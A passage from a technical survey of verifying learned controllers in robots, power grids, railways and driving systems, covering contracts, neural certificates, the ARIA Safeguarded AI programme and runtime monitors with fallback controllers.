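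In Quartey's LIMP system, the language model translates the instruction into temporal logic, and a conventional planner constructs a path and a sequence of actions that satisfy the formula. One instruction was to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it and watch out for the robot in front of the toy. LIMP located all three objects in images from an earlier mapping run, without a prepared list of objects, and treated the other robot as something to avoid. A user can inspect the formula and the chosen objects before the robot moves. The system assumes that nothing has moved since the mapping and that the robot already has the skills it needs.

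Quartey points out that learned models enter robot systems at different levels, which determine what remains open to inspection:

| Output of the learned model | Examples | What engineers can check before the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for the task | LIMP | The formula, the objects it refers to, and the plan |
| A choice of skill | SayCan | Whether the skill's preconditions hold and its place in the sequence is allowed |
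| A program that calls perception and control functions | Code as Policies | The program's text and the functions it calls |
| Motor commands | RT-2, OpenVLA, π0 | The next few commands, against physical limits |

### Models that go from images to motor commands

The systems in the last row are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movement commands. Such a model may well distinguish the red book from the blue one internally, but it does not pass this information to any other module. A checker therefore has no plan to examine and cannot tell from the next command which book the robot is reaching for.

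Verifying the whole network is not a realistic alternative. The learned controllers in the previous section's proofs had at most a few hundred units and a handful of inputs. For general-purpose models, Zheng and colleagues call full verification "technically remote" and note that many open-ended tasks are hard even to specify. They regard full verification as a long-term challenge and argue that safe deployment should not have to wait for it. In their architecture, a learned model may propose actions, but verified mechanisms decide whether those actions reach the motors, and a simpler controller can take over. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

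A lower layer like Takayama's could in principle do part of this job, because a governor works regardless of why a target was chosen. It could keep the robot away from walls at known positions, but it could not stop the robot from delivering the wrong medicine, since that mistake breaks no physical limit.

Manganaris and colleagues are more hopeful about applying formal methods to learned policies themselves. They argue that rewards and demonstrations, the usual ways of telling a robot what to do, cannot express complex tasks concisely and can lead to unsafe behaviour. A formal specification can guide training, and the trained policy can then be verified against it. But the specification has to refer to conditions that someone can evaluate, such as "the robot is in the conference room", so a policy that works from images still needs a reliable link between images and symbols.

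Quartey's PACTS system tries to build this link into the learned skill. Its network generates a short sequence of motor commands together with a prediction of which conditions, such as "holding the book", will be true after each one. A planner can use these predictions to choose the next skill or replan.

The network has to generate the commands and predictions jointly. Suppose a robot can reach past an obstacle on the left or the right, and only the left-hand movement closes a drawer. If the network chose the two outputs separately, it could command the right-hand movement and still predict a closed drawer. Joint generation can represent the link between movement and outcome, but Quartey cautions that it does not prove that the movements will have the predicted effects. The network may predict "holding the book" and the book may then slip, so confirming the grasp takes a new observation,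 for example from a force sensor in the gripper.

### When a symbol refers to the wrong object

Grounding means connecting symbols to things in the world. Suppose the formula requires the robot to bring book_2 to the sofa, but perception has attached that name to the wrong book. A plan to pick up book_2 and place it on the sofa satisfies the formula, yet the robot delivers the wrong book. The check misses the error because it compares the plan only with the formula, and both contain the same mistake.

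Such mistakes are easy to make because several books may be red, and "left of" can depend on where the speaker is standing. Missing an object can be more dangerous, because planners commonly treat any fact absent from their state as false. If the camera doesn't detect a person in the aisle, the plan check may treat the aisle as empty.

The risk grows with the number of objects. LIMP's instruction about the toy mentions three objects. If a vision system identified each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 86% of the time, and even a perfect check of the plan would not change that figure.

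The robot can also identify the right object but misjudge where it is. To locate an object, the robot combines the object's position in the image with the measured depth and the camera's position and direction. If the assumed camera direction is wrong by 2 degrees, the robot places an object 5 metres away about 17 centimetres to one side of its true position. That error uses up most of the 0.2 metres allowed for perception in the gap example.

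Grounding can also go out of date because the robot changes the scene as it works. Quartey's REALM system updates its three-dimensional map by moving an object to where the plan should have put it. The next instruction starts from this new map, which is wrong if the object slipped on the way. Some updates use generated images of surfaces the robot has not seen. Quartey stresses that matching such images is not the same as matching real sensor data.

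LIMP shows the user the selected objects, which can reveal a wrong choice before the robot acts. For a medicine, a barcode scan would check the choice independently of the camera's classification. Zheng and colleagues accept that testing will still be needed where nobody can prove the connection between symbols and the physical world.

### Language models as authors of specifications

Safety requirements are spread across regulations, manuals and accident reports, and turning them into formulas is slow. Zheng and colleagues expect language models to speed this up by extracting candidate rules, translating them and identifying missing assumptions. They cite TARGET, a system that converts traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and builds driving tests from it. Another, SAFE, does much the same with accident reports and road sketches.

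They recommend a cycle in which the model proposes an answer, an independent tool checks it, and the model uses any error to try again. This works well when the tool can decide whether the answer is right. For example, a proof checker can accept or reject a proof written by a language model, so nobody has to trust the model.

A specification is different, because the standard it has to meet is what people intended. A tool can check that a formula is grammatical, that some behaviour satisfies it and that it does not contradict other rules. A formula can pass all these checks and still state the wrong requirement. Quartey gives the example of a robot that should go to the kitchen and then to the fridge:

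◇(kitchen ∧ ◇fridge)

This formula requires the robot to visit the kitchen and to visit the fridge at the same time or later, but it allows the robot to visit the fridge first as well. For a hospital robot that must go to the washing station before the ward, a similar formula would accept the route ward, washing station, ward. An additional clause is needed to forbid the ward until the robot has washed.

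Experts make such mistakes too. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues describes an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and prints the rule as □busy ⇒ ¬inside, in slightly different notation. By the usual convention, □ applies only to "busy". The formula then means that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is outside it at the start. The intended rule needs brackets:

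□(busy ⇒ ¬inside)

A robot that starts outside and walks into a meeting a minute later satisfies the version without brackets. A verifier could prove that version for every possible run, but the proof would not protect the people in the meeting. It could do harm if the building's manager saw the word "verified" and stopped testing.

Concrete examples can expose such errors. A tool can generate a few behaviours that the formula accepts and a few that it rejects, and an engineer can check whether each verdict is right. One accepted run in which the robot interrupts a meeting would reveal the missing brackets. Engineers can also check the formula against records of past accidents to see whether it would have flagged them.

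If the same language model writes both the controller and its specification, one misunderstanding can affect both. The model might interpret "distance to the worker" as the distance between centres instead of between nearest points. The controller would then pass verification and still come too close to the worker.

Engineers can compute some contracts instead of writing them by hand. Damera and colleagues argue that a language model designs to its prompt, without the knowledge of a particular robot's contracts that human engineers pick up in design reviews. It can also produce designs faster than a team can investigate them, so any omission in the prompt is more likely to reach the finished system. A requirement computed as a quotient includes every need stated in the neighbouring modules' contracts, and engineers can recompute it when one of those contracts changes. People still have to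 make sure that the contracts of the whole system and of the existing modules are correct. If the perception module tolerates turns of only 0.6 radians per second but its contract states 0.8, the computed requirement will contain the same error.

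## Power grids and other networks of coupled subsystems

A robot's modules mostly pass information in one direction, from perception to planning to control. In a power grid, thousands of controllers act at once, and each changes the conditions for the others. When an inverter in one street injects reactive power, it raises the voltage there and in the next street. The inverter in the next street reacts, which changes the voltage in the first street again.

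Neighbouring areas of a grid exchange power as well as messages. An area can't reject a change in the power flowing through its lines the way a module can reject a late or implausible message and fall back on a safe default. If a large plant disconnects, the flows on the lines change almost immediately, even if the new flows violate the contracts. A contract for one area therefore has to limit how strongly the area passes physical disturbances on to its neighbours.

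The grid's layout also changes when lines fail, operators switch lines off for repairs, or customers connect new solar panels. A grid with 100 lines has 100 layouts with one line missing and 4,950 with two missing, and a proof for the complete grid does not automatically cover any of them.

### The small-gain argument

Suppose two areas of a grid each have their own voltage controller. Let d₁ and d₂ be the largest deviations from normal voltage in the two areas, in kilovolts. Engineers have analysed each area separately and found that

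d₁ ≤ 0.5 d₂ + 1

d₂ ≤ 1.5 d₁ + 1

The 1 in each line accounts for local disturbances. The factors 0.5 and 1.5 are the gains, which measure how strongly one area's deviation affects the other. Substituting the second line into the first gives d₁ ≤ 0.75 d₁ + 1.5, so d₁ is at most 6 and d₂ is at most 1.5 × 6 + 1 = 10.

Each area's bound relies on the other's, like the circular contracts discussed earlier. The reasoning is valid here because a disturbance shrinks to at most 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its size each time it goes round the loop. The reasoning also requires finite deviations, so engineers apply the inequalities to the largest deviation up to a given moment and then move that moment later.

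If the team in area 2 retrains its controller and the gain rises from 1.5 to 2.1, the product of the gains becomes 1.05 and the substitution gives d₁ ≤ 1.05 d₁ + 1.5. Every positive d₁ satisfies this inequality, so it gives no bound. The grid may still be stable, but the two contracts no longer rule out a disturbance that grows by 5% on each trip round the loop and doubles after about 15 trips.

Testing area 2 alone would probably not reveal the problem. With area 1 held steady, area 2 deviates by at most 1 kilovolt with either controller. If the testers move area 1 by 1 kilovolt, the change of controller raises the bound on area 2's deviation only from 2.5 to 3.1 kilovolts. The team's contract needs to limit the gain and leave a margin. A gain of 1.8 would keep the product of the two gains at 0.9, but the bounds would grow to 15 and 28 kilovolts, which may be too large to be useful.

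### Certificates for strings of vehicles, drones and inverters

In a line of cars, a disturbance can grow as it travels backwards. If every driver slows down by 5% more than the car in front, a 1 m/s drop in speed at the first car becomes a drop of almost 11 m/s at the fiftieth. A line is called string stable if disturbances do not grow in this way.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, extend the small-gain argument to any number of vehicles or other agents. Each agent i has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which measures how far the agent is from its desired state. At every step it must satisfy

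Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(now) + ψ|dᵢ|

where the sum covers the agent itself and its neighbours, γᵢⱼ are the gains, dᵢ is the outside disturbance and ψ is its weight. The gains for each agent must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε greater than zero.

The proof tracks the largest V among the agents. At each step, this value is at most 1 − ε times its previous value, plus the effect of new disturbances. The initial deviations therefore die away, and disturbances of size D can sustain a largest V of at most ψD/ε. With ε = 0.1, ψ = 1 and D = 2, this bound is 20, whether there are five agents or 5,000.

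Before the retraining, the two grid areas satisfy this rule only if engineers measure the deviations in suitable units. With area 2's deviation in kilovolts, one gain is 1.5, which is greater than 1. In units of 1.75 kilovolts, the gains become 0.875 and 0.86. If V is learned, training can find a suitable scale automatically. After the retraining, no choice of units brings both gains below 1.

Zhou and colleagues train the Lyapunov functions, the gains and the controllers together, using the same cycle of training and verification as for a single controller. Agents with identical dynamics and equivalent positions in the network can share a certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one agent of each kind. Training and verification took about 1,100 seconds for platoons of either 10 or 50 vehicles, about 1,200 seconds for 20 drones, and about 1,050 seconds for 50 inverters in a microgrid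 (a small local power network). Without shared certificates, the method exceeded its four-hour limit for 6 drones and for 10 inverters.

New agents can also join a verified system without re-verification of the existing agents, provided the existing agents do not react to the new ones. When five vehicles joined a verified platoon of five, skipping this step reduced verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. The researchers tested the method only on vehicles and drones. It suits a platoon in which each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, but it would rarely suit a power grid, because a new inverter changes the power flows at the existing ones.

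The verifier checks a learned model of the dynamics, so Zhou and colleagues add a margin for the difference between the model and the real system. They measure the model's error on a grid of points and allow for larger errors between them. This allowance requires a limit on how fast the true dynamics can change, which they assume is known. The certificate also applies only while every agent stays in the region the verifier covered.

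In simulations where the speed of the lead vehicle varied by 7 m/s every 15 seconds, the original learned controller amplified the variation by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the certified controller, the factor was 0.993. The certificate guarantees only a bound that does not grow with the number of agents, so it does not imply a factor below 1.

### Systems in which more always leads to more

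Some networks are monotone, which makes much larger proofs possible. A system is monotone if raising any part of its state or input never lowers any part of its later state. Many traffic models are monotone because, in these models, adding cars to one section of road never leads to fewer cars anywhere later.

Suppose each road section starts with between 0 and 5 vehicles and becomes unsafe above 40. In a monotone system, the worst case is 5 vehicles on every section and the highest possible inflow. If that case stays safe, all the others do too. For 1,000 sections, a verifier can check one corner of the range of starting states instead of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

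A worst-case simulation covers only a finite period, so proving safety for unlimited time still requires a certificate. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove that a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, provided that "unsafe" means some quantity is too high. They train a neural network, monotone by design, as the certificate and check it at the corners of a finite number of boxes. If the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere in those boxes.

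Certifying the traffic model with 1,000 sections took 542 seconds. In all the reported results, the number of simulator queries is n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of states and K is the number of successive steps that the certificate considers together. For the traffic model K was 50,000, which accounts for 150,000 of the 151,001 queries. With K = 1, even a two-section road needed 103,000 boxes. Training can also fail to reach zero loss, in which case the result is inconclusive.

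The largest example has 13,659 oscillators connected like the buses in a model of the European transmission grid, and took 787 seconds. It is far larger than the systems covered by the other learned certificates described here, but much simpler than a real grid. Each oscillator has its own control input and only one state, its phase angle. The model has no voltages or protection equipment, so it could not reproduce the Iberian blackout.

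Alavi and colleagues assume without checking that the system is monotone. The assumption fails if a controller overcorrects, for example by opening a valve so wide for a full tank that the tank ends up emptier than one that started half full. The highest corner is then no longer the worst case. The researchers point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings usually loosen the bounds, and their experiments use systems that are already monotone.

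### Where to draw the boundaries between areas

Engineers can also choose how to divide a network. If the areas are small, each calculation is quick but has to allow for anything that might happen in neighbouring areas. Larger areas take more computation, but the assumptions about their neighbours can be less cautious.

Kanno and colleagues, whose condition for decomposing a network appeared earlier, measured this trade-off on a simulated ring of 12 agents. Each agent has two water tanks and a pump that also feeds the next agent's upper tank. Some agents must keep their upper tank within 5 units of its normal level, and others within 8. The margin in the table is the amount by which the worst group satisfies its requirements, and a negative margin means the group could not guarantee them.

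| Division of the ring | Worst margin | Longest computation for one group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | −2.18 | 0.3 s |
| 3 groups of 4 | −1.76 | 5.3 s |
| 2 groups of 6 | +1.24 | 27 s |
| 1 group of 12 | +2.83 | 162 s |
| Groups of 4, 2, 3 and 3, with chosen boundaries | +0.82 | 5.4 s |

In the last row, the researchers placed the boundaries so that only agents with the looser requirement are exposed to another group. This made a safe division almost as quick to compute as the unsafe division into three equal groups. A grid operator could similarly avoid drawing a boundary next to a hospital or a sensitive factory.

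Changing the boundaries between subsystems normally requires a new check for circular assumptions. Kanno and colleagues prove that this check is unnecessary if only one agent makes restrictive assumptions about its neighbours, or if all such assumptions concern a single agent. In a ring, any weaker condition would allow some division of the network in which the contracts do not imply the requirement for the whole network. These results hold for any dynamics, but the controllers in the simulation rely on a linear model and include no learned components.

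### Neural stability analysis of power systems

A certificate for one grid layout is of limited use if the layout changes every week. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2025) therefore trains small networks for the building blocks of a grid. One network serves every generator bus, another serves every line, and so on. For a new layout, a program combines their outputs without retraining.

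This method was first used to analyse large disturbances such as short circuits. Nine networks each contribute to an energy function for the whole grid. If the energy after a fault is below a threshold and never increases, the grid returns to normal operation, much as a ball that starts below the rim of a bowl settles at the bottom.

Han and colleagues used a solver to formally check that the energy never increases, within a small tolerance, on small grids. The initial training set had 200 of these grids, with 6 to 15 buses each. For medium grids (at least 50 buses) and large grids (at least 200), they checked only samples. They also simulated 1,000 short circuits on each of four standard test grids, with 5, 14, 39 and 118 buses, and the energy behaved as required.

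Han and colleagues argue that a guarantee for medium grids is "almost assured" because the same networks passed formal checks on many small ones. This extrapolation is plausible. The underlying model also omits line losses. It holds voltage magnitudes constant, so the energy function could not have detected the cascade of rising voltages in the Iberian blackout, which they cite as a reason for better stability analysis.

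Their other application concerns small disturbances in microgrids. Each bus evaluates a number from its own settings and those of its lines. If the number is negative at every bus, the method declares the microgrid stable. The researchers trained this condition on one microgrid at a time, then tried it on the others. The table shows how many of the "stable" verdicts were correct:

| Trained on | Tested on 4 buses | Tested on 33 buses | Tested on 123 buses |
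|---|---|---|---|
| 4 buses | 100% | 63.1% | 7.0% |
| 33 buses | 97.3% | 100% | 23.6% |
| 123 buses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The condition trained on 4 buses was thus wrong about 93% of the settings it accepted for the largest microgrid. Every bus had passed its local test, but the training did not ensure that passing these tests would make a larger network stable. In the small-gain argument, a theorem proves that the whole network is stable if its subsystems pass their local tests.

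Training on the largest microgrid gave much better results, but after one bus was removed from that microgrid, the condition remained valid in only 40 of 42 cases. This evidence comes entirely from samples, and the condition was not formally verified. The method is also conservative. On the 123-bus microgrid, it seems to have recognised about 16% of the stable settings, compared with 6.6% for a condition that engineers derived by hand.

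### Networks that approximate power-flow decisions

Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading any line. A trained neural network can approximate the solution much faster than a conventional program can compute it. But the approximation can break a limit, so researchers use neural network verifiers to find the largest possible violation.

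For example, suppose a town imports cheap power through a line with a limit of 100 megawatts and generates the rest locally. The best import for a demand of d megawatts is d up to 100, and 100 above that. A trained network might compute

import = d − 0.9 ReLU(d − 98)

This stays within the limit for demands up to 118 megawatts. At 150 it gives 103.2, an overload of 3.2 megawatts. Tests may miss the overload if demand in the test data rarely exceeds 115, but a verifier that covers the whole range from 80 to 150 finds it.

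Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced neural network verification to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They verified networks that classify operating points as secure or insecure, for instance by whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any single component. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which binary variables record whether each ReLU unit is active. This let them prove that all operating points in a region receive the same classification. Their largest test grid had 162 buses.

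In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that choose generator outputs, on grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst-case violations were up to ten times as large as the worst found by sampling. As in the example, the worst cases occurred at the edge of the range of demands. Training the networks on a wider range of demands than they would face in use reduced the worst-case violations.

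Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) addressed the next obstacle, speed, in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*. They adapted alpha-beta-CROWN to check all line limits together and reported speedups that could exceed a factor of 100 over a standard optimisation program.

Most of these results use a linear approximation of power flow. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the nonlinear equations for alternating current. They included the worst-case violations in the training objective and reported bounds for all operating limits on grids of 57 to 793 buses.

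Even when the worst violation is bounded, violations can still occur. An operator can compensate by giving the network stricter limits than the real ones. In the example, giving it a limit of 96 megawatts would leave room for the worst violation of 3.2 megawatts. These proofs also cover only a single decision. They do not show that the grid settles safely at the new setpoints, or what happens if other controllers react on the way. Engineers also need a stability argument, such as the one by Yuan and colleagues for learned voltage control.

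### Railway interlocking

Compositional verification already works on large layouts in railway signalling, where the system contains no learned components. An interlocking is the system that sets signals and points so that trains cannot collide or derail. It must never give two trains conflicting routes or move a set of points while a train is on them.

A station with 200 track sections, each either free or occupied, has about 10⁶⁰ combinations. If engineers divide it into ten equal parts, each part has only about a million.

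Haxthausen and Fantechi (2023), in *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems*, prove that under stated conditions, the whole network is safe if every part of such a division is safe. At each cut, a sound abstraction replaces the rest of the railway. It includes some information about routes that cross the cut, because a large station reserves whole routes, not just single sections. In their experiments, the division made verification much faster and let them verify larger stations.

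Compositional verification is easier for a railway than for a power grid. Engineers wrote every rule in the interlocking, so each part has an exact specification. Trains influence a neighbouring part only by crossing the boundary on a known track, whereas a change of power in one place affects flows throughout the connected grid. A railway can also respond safely to most faults by turning the signals red and stopping the trains, while disconnecting everything in a grid causes a blackout.

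### The Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme to obtain mathematical guarantees for AI in settings like the power grid. According to Nora Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (revised May 2026), the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can be economically valuable in safety-critical work while operating under such guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", frameworks that verify a system's safety before it is used. The programme's tools initially focused on controlling cyber-physical systems, in which computers run physical processes.

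One of its projects concerns the electricity grid. As PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains, Great Britain will have to integrate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. By shifting when they use power, these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. A central program can't control so many devices, so the researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to coordinate.

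This method lacks safety guarantees, and PSAL Oxford says this keeps grid operators and other companies from adopting it. The project therefore aims to develop test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to the gatekeeper approach. Its listed results from 2026 are a learning method that coordinates many devices within network limits, and a study of AI data centres that help stabilise grid frequency by capping their processors' power. PSAL Oxford does not describe either result as formally verified.

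In November 2025 the programme changed direction. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools, but he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, and ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed.

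The money originally meant for adapting AI models, which Ammann puts at £18 million, went to the tools instead. The tools are now intended for a wider range of tasks, including verifying software and hardware. In her thesis, she adds a political reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

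Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these connections but now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. He also expected quicker results in information technology than in physical systems, and speed mattered more to him because he had come to think AI would change society sooner than he had assumed.

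Control of physical systems remains part of the programme, and Ammann names balancing energy grids as a possible application. She warns that it may not be feasible to find an explicit formula proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and considers learned certificates a promising alternative. Neither she nor Dalrymple attributes the programme's change of direction to a failed attempt, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical control are impossible. However, it makes the programme's first demonstration likely to concern messages. A verified firewall could stop an attacker from sending a false command to an inverter, but it would not limit the gain of a badly retrained controller that sends its commands through the proper channel.

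## Monitoring the contracts while the system runs

A design-time proof describes a model and carries over to the real machine only while its assumptions hold. The crosswind proof assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and no further analysis can show that the wind on a real road will stay within that limit. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that the papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely state those about neural networks. One of their examples is conformal prediction's assumption that operating data follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

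A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether an assumption or a guarantee still holds while the system runs. It checks only the current run, whereas a proof covers every run of the model. But monitoring gives precise information about how the system actually behaves, according to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024).

### What a monitor can observe

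The clauses of the emergency brake differ in how easily a program can check them while the car drives:

| Clause | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|
| The controller's inputs are in the range covered by its proof | Each input against its limits |
| A message arrives every T seconds | The arrival time against a clock |
| Under full braking, the car slows by at least a | The measured deceleration, but only once the car is braking |
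| Light and weather are within the operating conditions | Light and rain sensors, which may not register glare or an unfamiliar scene |
| The reported gap is within ε of the true gap | Nothing directly, because the car does not know the true gap |

The last clause matters most for a learned perception module. Zheng and colleagues add that a monitor may be unable to check a verified property because the property depends on future behaviour or because checking it takes too long.

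A monitor can still find some perception errors by comparing reports with each other. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry. Perception reports a gap of 40 metres and, half a second later, 38 metres. The car has travelled 10 metres, but the reported gap has shrunk by only 2. The contract allows each report an error of up to 2 metres, which could explain at most 4 metres of the 8-metre difference, so at least one report broke the contract. However, if both reports were 6 metres too long, the reported gap would shrink by the correct 10 metres and the monitor would raise no alarm.

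### Switching to a fallback controller

An alarm is useful only if the machine can do something safe in response. The Simplex architecture pairs the learned controller with a simpler, verified fallback controller. At each control step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to by the next step.
3. If the fallback controller could still recover from the predicted state, the command goes to the motors.
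4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

Suppose the fallback is full braking at 8 m/s², which stops the car from 20 m/s in 25 metres. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and for now there are no delays or measurement errors. At a gap of 27.5 metres, the learned controller proposes to hold the car's speed. This would leave 25.5 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 25.5 metres the controller proposes the same again, which would leave 23.5 metres. The monitor blocks this, the fallback brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

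A monitor that checked only the current state would allow the second command too, because the car could still stop from 25.5 metres. It would switch to the fallback at 23.5 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s. The monitor therefore has to switch before the next step could take the system into a state from which the fallback can't recover. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) similarly requires the backup to be active before the system becomes unsafe or leaves the backup's safe region.

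The proof is again by induction. If the car starts in a recoverable state, every permitted command leads to another recoverable state, so the fallback always takes over in time. The proof requires no knowledge of the learned controller, which could propose any command.

Simplex depends on information about the car's state. If perception can overstate the gap by 2 metres, the monitor has to subtract 2 metres from every report. With an error of 6 metres, the monitor would fail because it would use the same wrong report as the learned controller. Simplex protects against bad control decisions, but it relies on the perception contract. The set of recoverable states also has to fit the road conditions. The car needs 50 metres to stop on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s².

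In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address changing conditions for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Whether the fallback can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends. Before deployment, they divide the possible curvatures into ranges and compute, for each range, the positions and headings from which the fallback keeps the robot within the limit and returns it to a small region around the path. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet while recovering, and allows a command only if the fallback can recover under all of them. A single set of positions and headings that worked for every possible curvature would be much smaller, so the monitor would interrupt the learned controller more often.

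The robot also has several versions of the fallback controller, which run at different speeds, for example. A command is acceptable if any one of them could recover. The learned controller gets control back only when the robot is well inside the small region around the path. Without this margin, control could switch back and forth rapidly at the boundary.

The monitor looks up precomputed regions, so each decision is fast, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Jäger and colleagues report that the robot stayed safe both when they injected faults and when they used a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. For realistic dynamics, they used a more detailed simulation to find how far ahead the monitor must predict, then tested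 that prediction horizon on the robot. The horizon therefore comes from testing, and Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold calibrated by testing is not a formal guarantee.

### Tracing crashes to broken contracts

In a simulator, a monitor can check even the perception contract, because the simulator records the true position of every car. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta used this in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) to analyse InterFuser, a publicly available driving agent, in the CARLA simulator.

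Their contracts resemble those of the emergency brake. Perception has to locate other cars to within 2 metres. Control has to brake whenever the estimated gap is at most the stopping distance plus 1 metre. They used the tool OCRA to prove that these contracts, together with others about the road and the other cars, rule out a frontal crash. They then generated 144 traffic situations on a three-lane highway with two other cars, and ran each in two kinds of weather.

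The agent crashed in 62 of the 288 runs. For each crash, Goyal and colleagues checked which contracts it had broken in the final unbroken period of danger:

| Contracts broken before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Perception and control | 51 |
| Perception only | 7 |
| Control only | 1 |
| Neither | 3 |

The three runs in the last row should be impossible if the contracts rule out a crash. In each, another car hit the agent's car while changing lanes and dragged it forward, and the crash detector wrongly counted this as a frontal collision. The monitors had exposed a mistake in how the researchers translated the proof's definition of "crash" into the simulator.

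To analyze the 52 control failures, they split control into a planner, which computes how far the car can safely drive, and a decision module, which applies the brakes. Both broke their contracts in 41 cases, the planner alone in 8 and the decision module alone in 3. From these results, an engineer would know to work on perception and the planner first, although a contract violation before a crash did not necessarily cause it.

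Only one of the 62 crashes was avoidable by the study's definition, which requires the car to have had room to stop at some moment in that final period. This doesn't show that the agent was blameless, because InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres and the analysis also ignored cars farther away. At the assumed braking rate of 4.6 m/s², a car needs 20 metres to stop from about 49 km/h. At higher speeds, a stationary car would already be too close when the analysis first counted it as being ahead. A contract that specified the detection range needed at each speed would have shown this before any simulation.

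The agent broke the perception contract in 169 runs, so at least 107 of those runs ended without a crash. Checking the contract is useful for debugging because it reveals faults that happened to do no harm. If violations had triggered emergency braking, they would have interrupted many harmless runs.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

On a real machine, a monitor often can't determine whether an assumption holds, but it can estimate the probability. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use such estimates in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption, and calibrate the monitors so that when one outputs 80%, its assumption holds about 80% of the time. They then combine the outputs according to the logic of the proof.

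If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, and their monitors estimate the probabilities of this at 90% and 80%, the simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them, which gives 72%. This treats the assumptions as independent. If a single cause tends to break both, the true probability can be as high as 80%, so the product is a cautious estimate. When the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work, assuming independence can instead make the estimate too high. With the same probabilities, it gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%, but if the more reliable sensor fails only when the other does, the true probability is 90%.

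They tested the method in simulation on two systems with neural controllers. One was the mountain car, which had to reach the top of its hill within 110 steps. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to keep between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would get stuck. In each case, one monitor estimated whether the system's state was among those covered by the proof. The other checked whether recent observations fitted the model of the system's motion. The table shows how likely a monitor was to give a higher score to a safe case than to an unsafe one, where guessing would give 0.5:

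| Monitor | Mountain car (2,002 runs) | Underwater vehicle (194 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Both combinations did better than either monitor alone. The Bayesian combination needs data from both monitors on the same runs, while the product lets teams develop their monitors independently.

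Calibration was less successful. In the worst confidence band, the product overstated the mountain car's chance of success by about 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence. This worked for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped the mountain car, because one monitor became more overconfident when its confidence was already at least 90%. This is a serious weakness because a switching rule would rely on high scores to let the learned controller continue. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such scores as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

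### Correcting perception while the car drives

Instead of raising an alarm, a program can make the controller more cautious when perception is uncertain. Miao and colleagues do this with an inverse perception contract, in three steps:

1. A small neural network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and reported values, turns each report into a set of possible true states.
2. A program selects the riskiest of these, such as the one closest to the car ahead or to the edge of the lane.
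3. The controller acts as if that were the true state.

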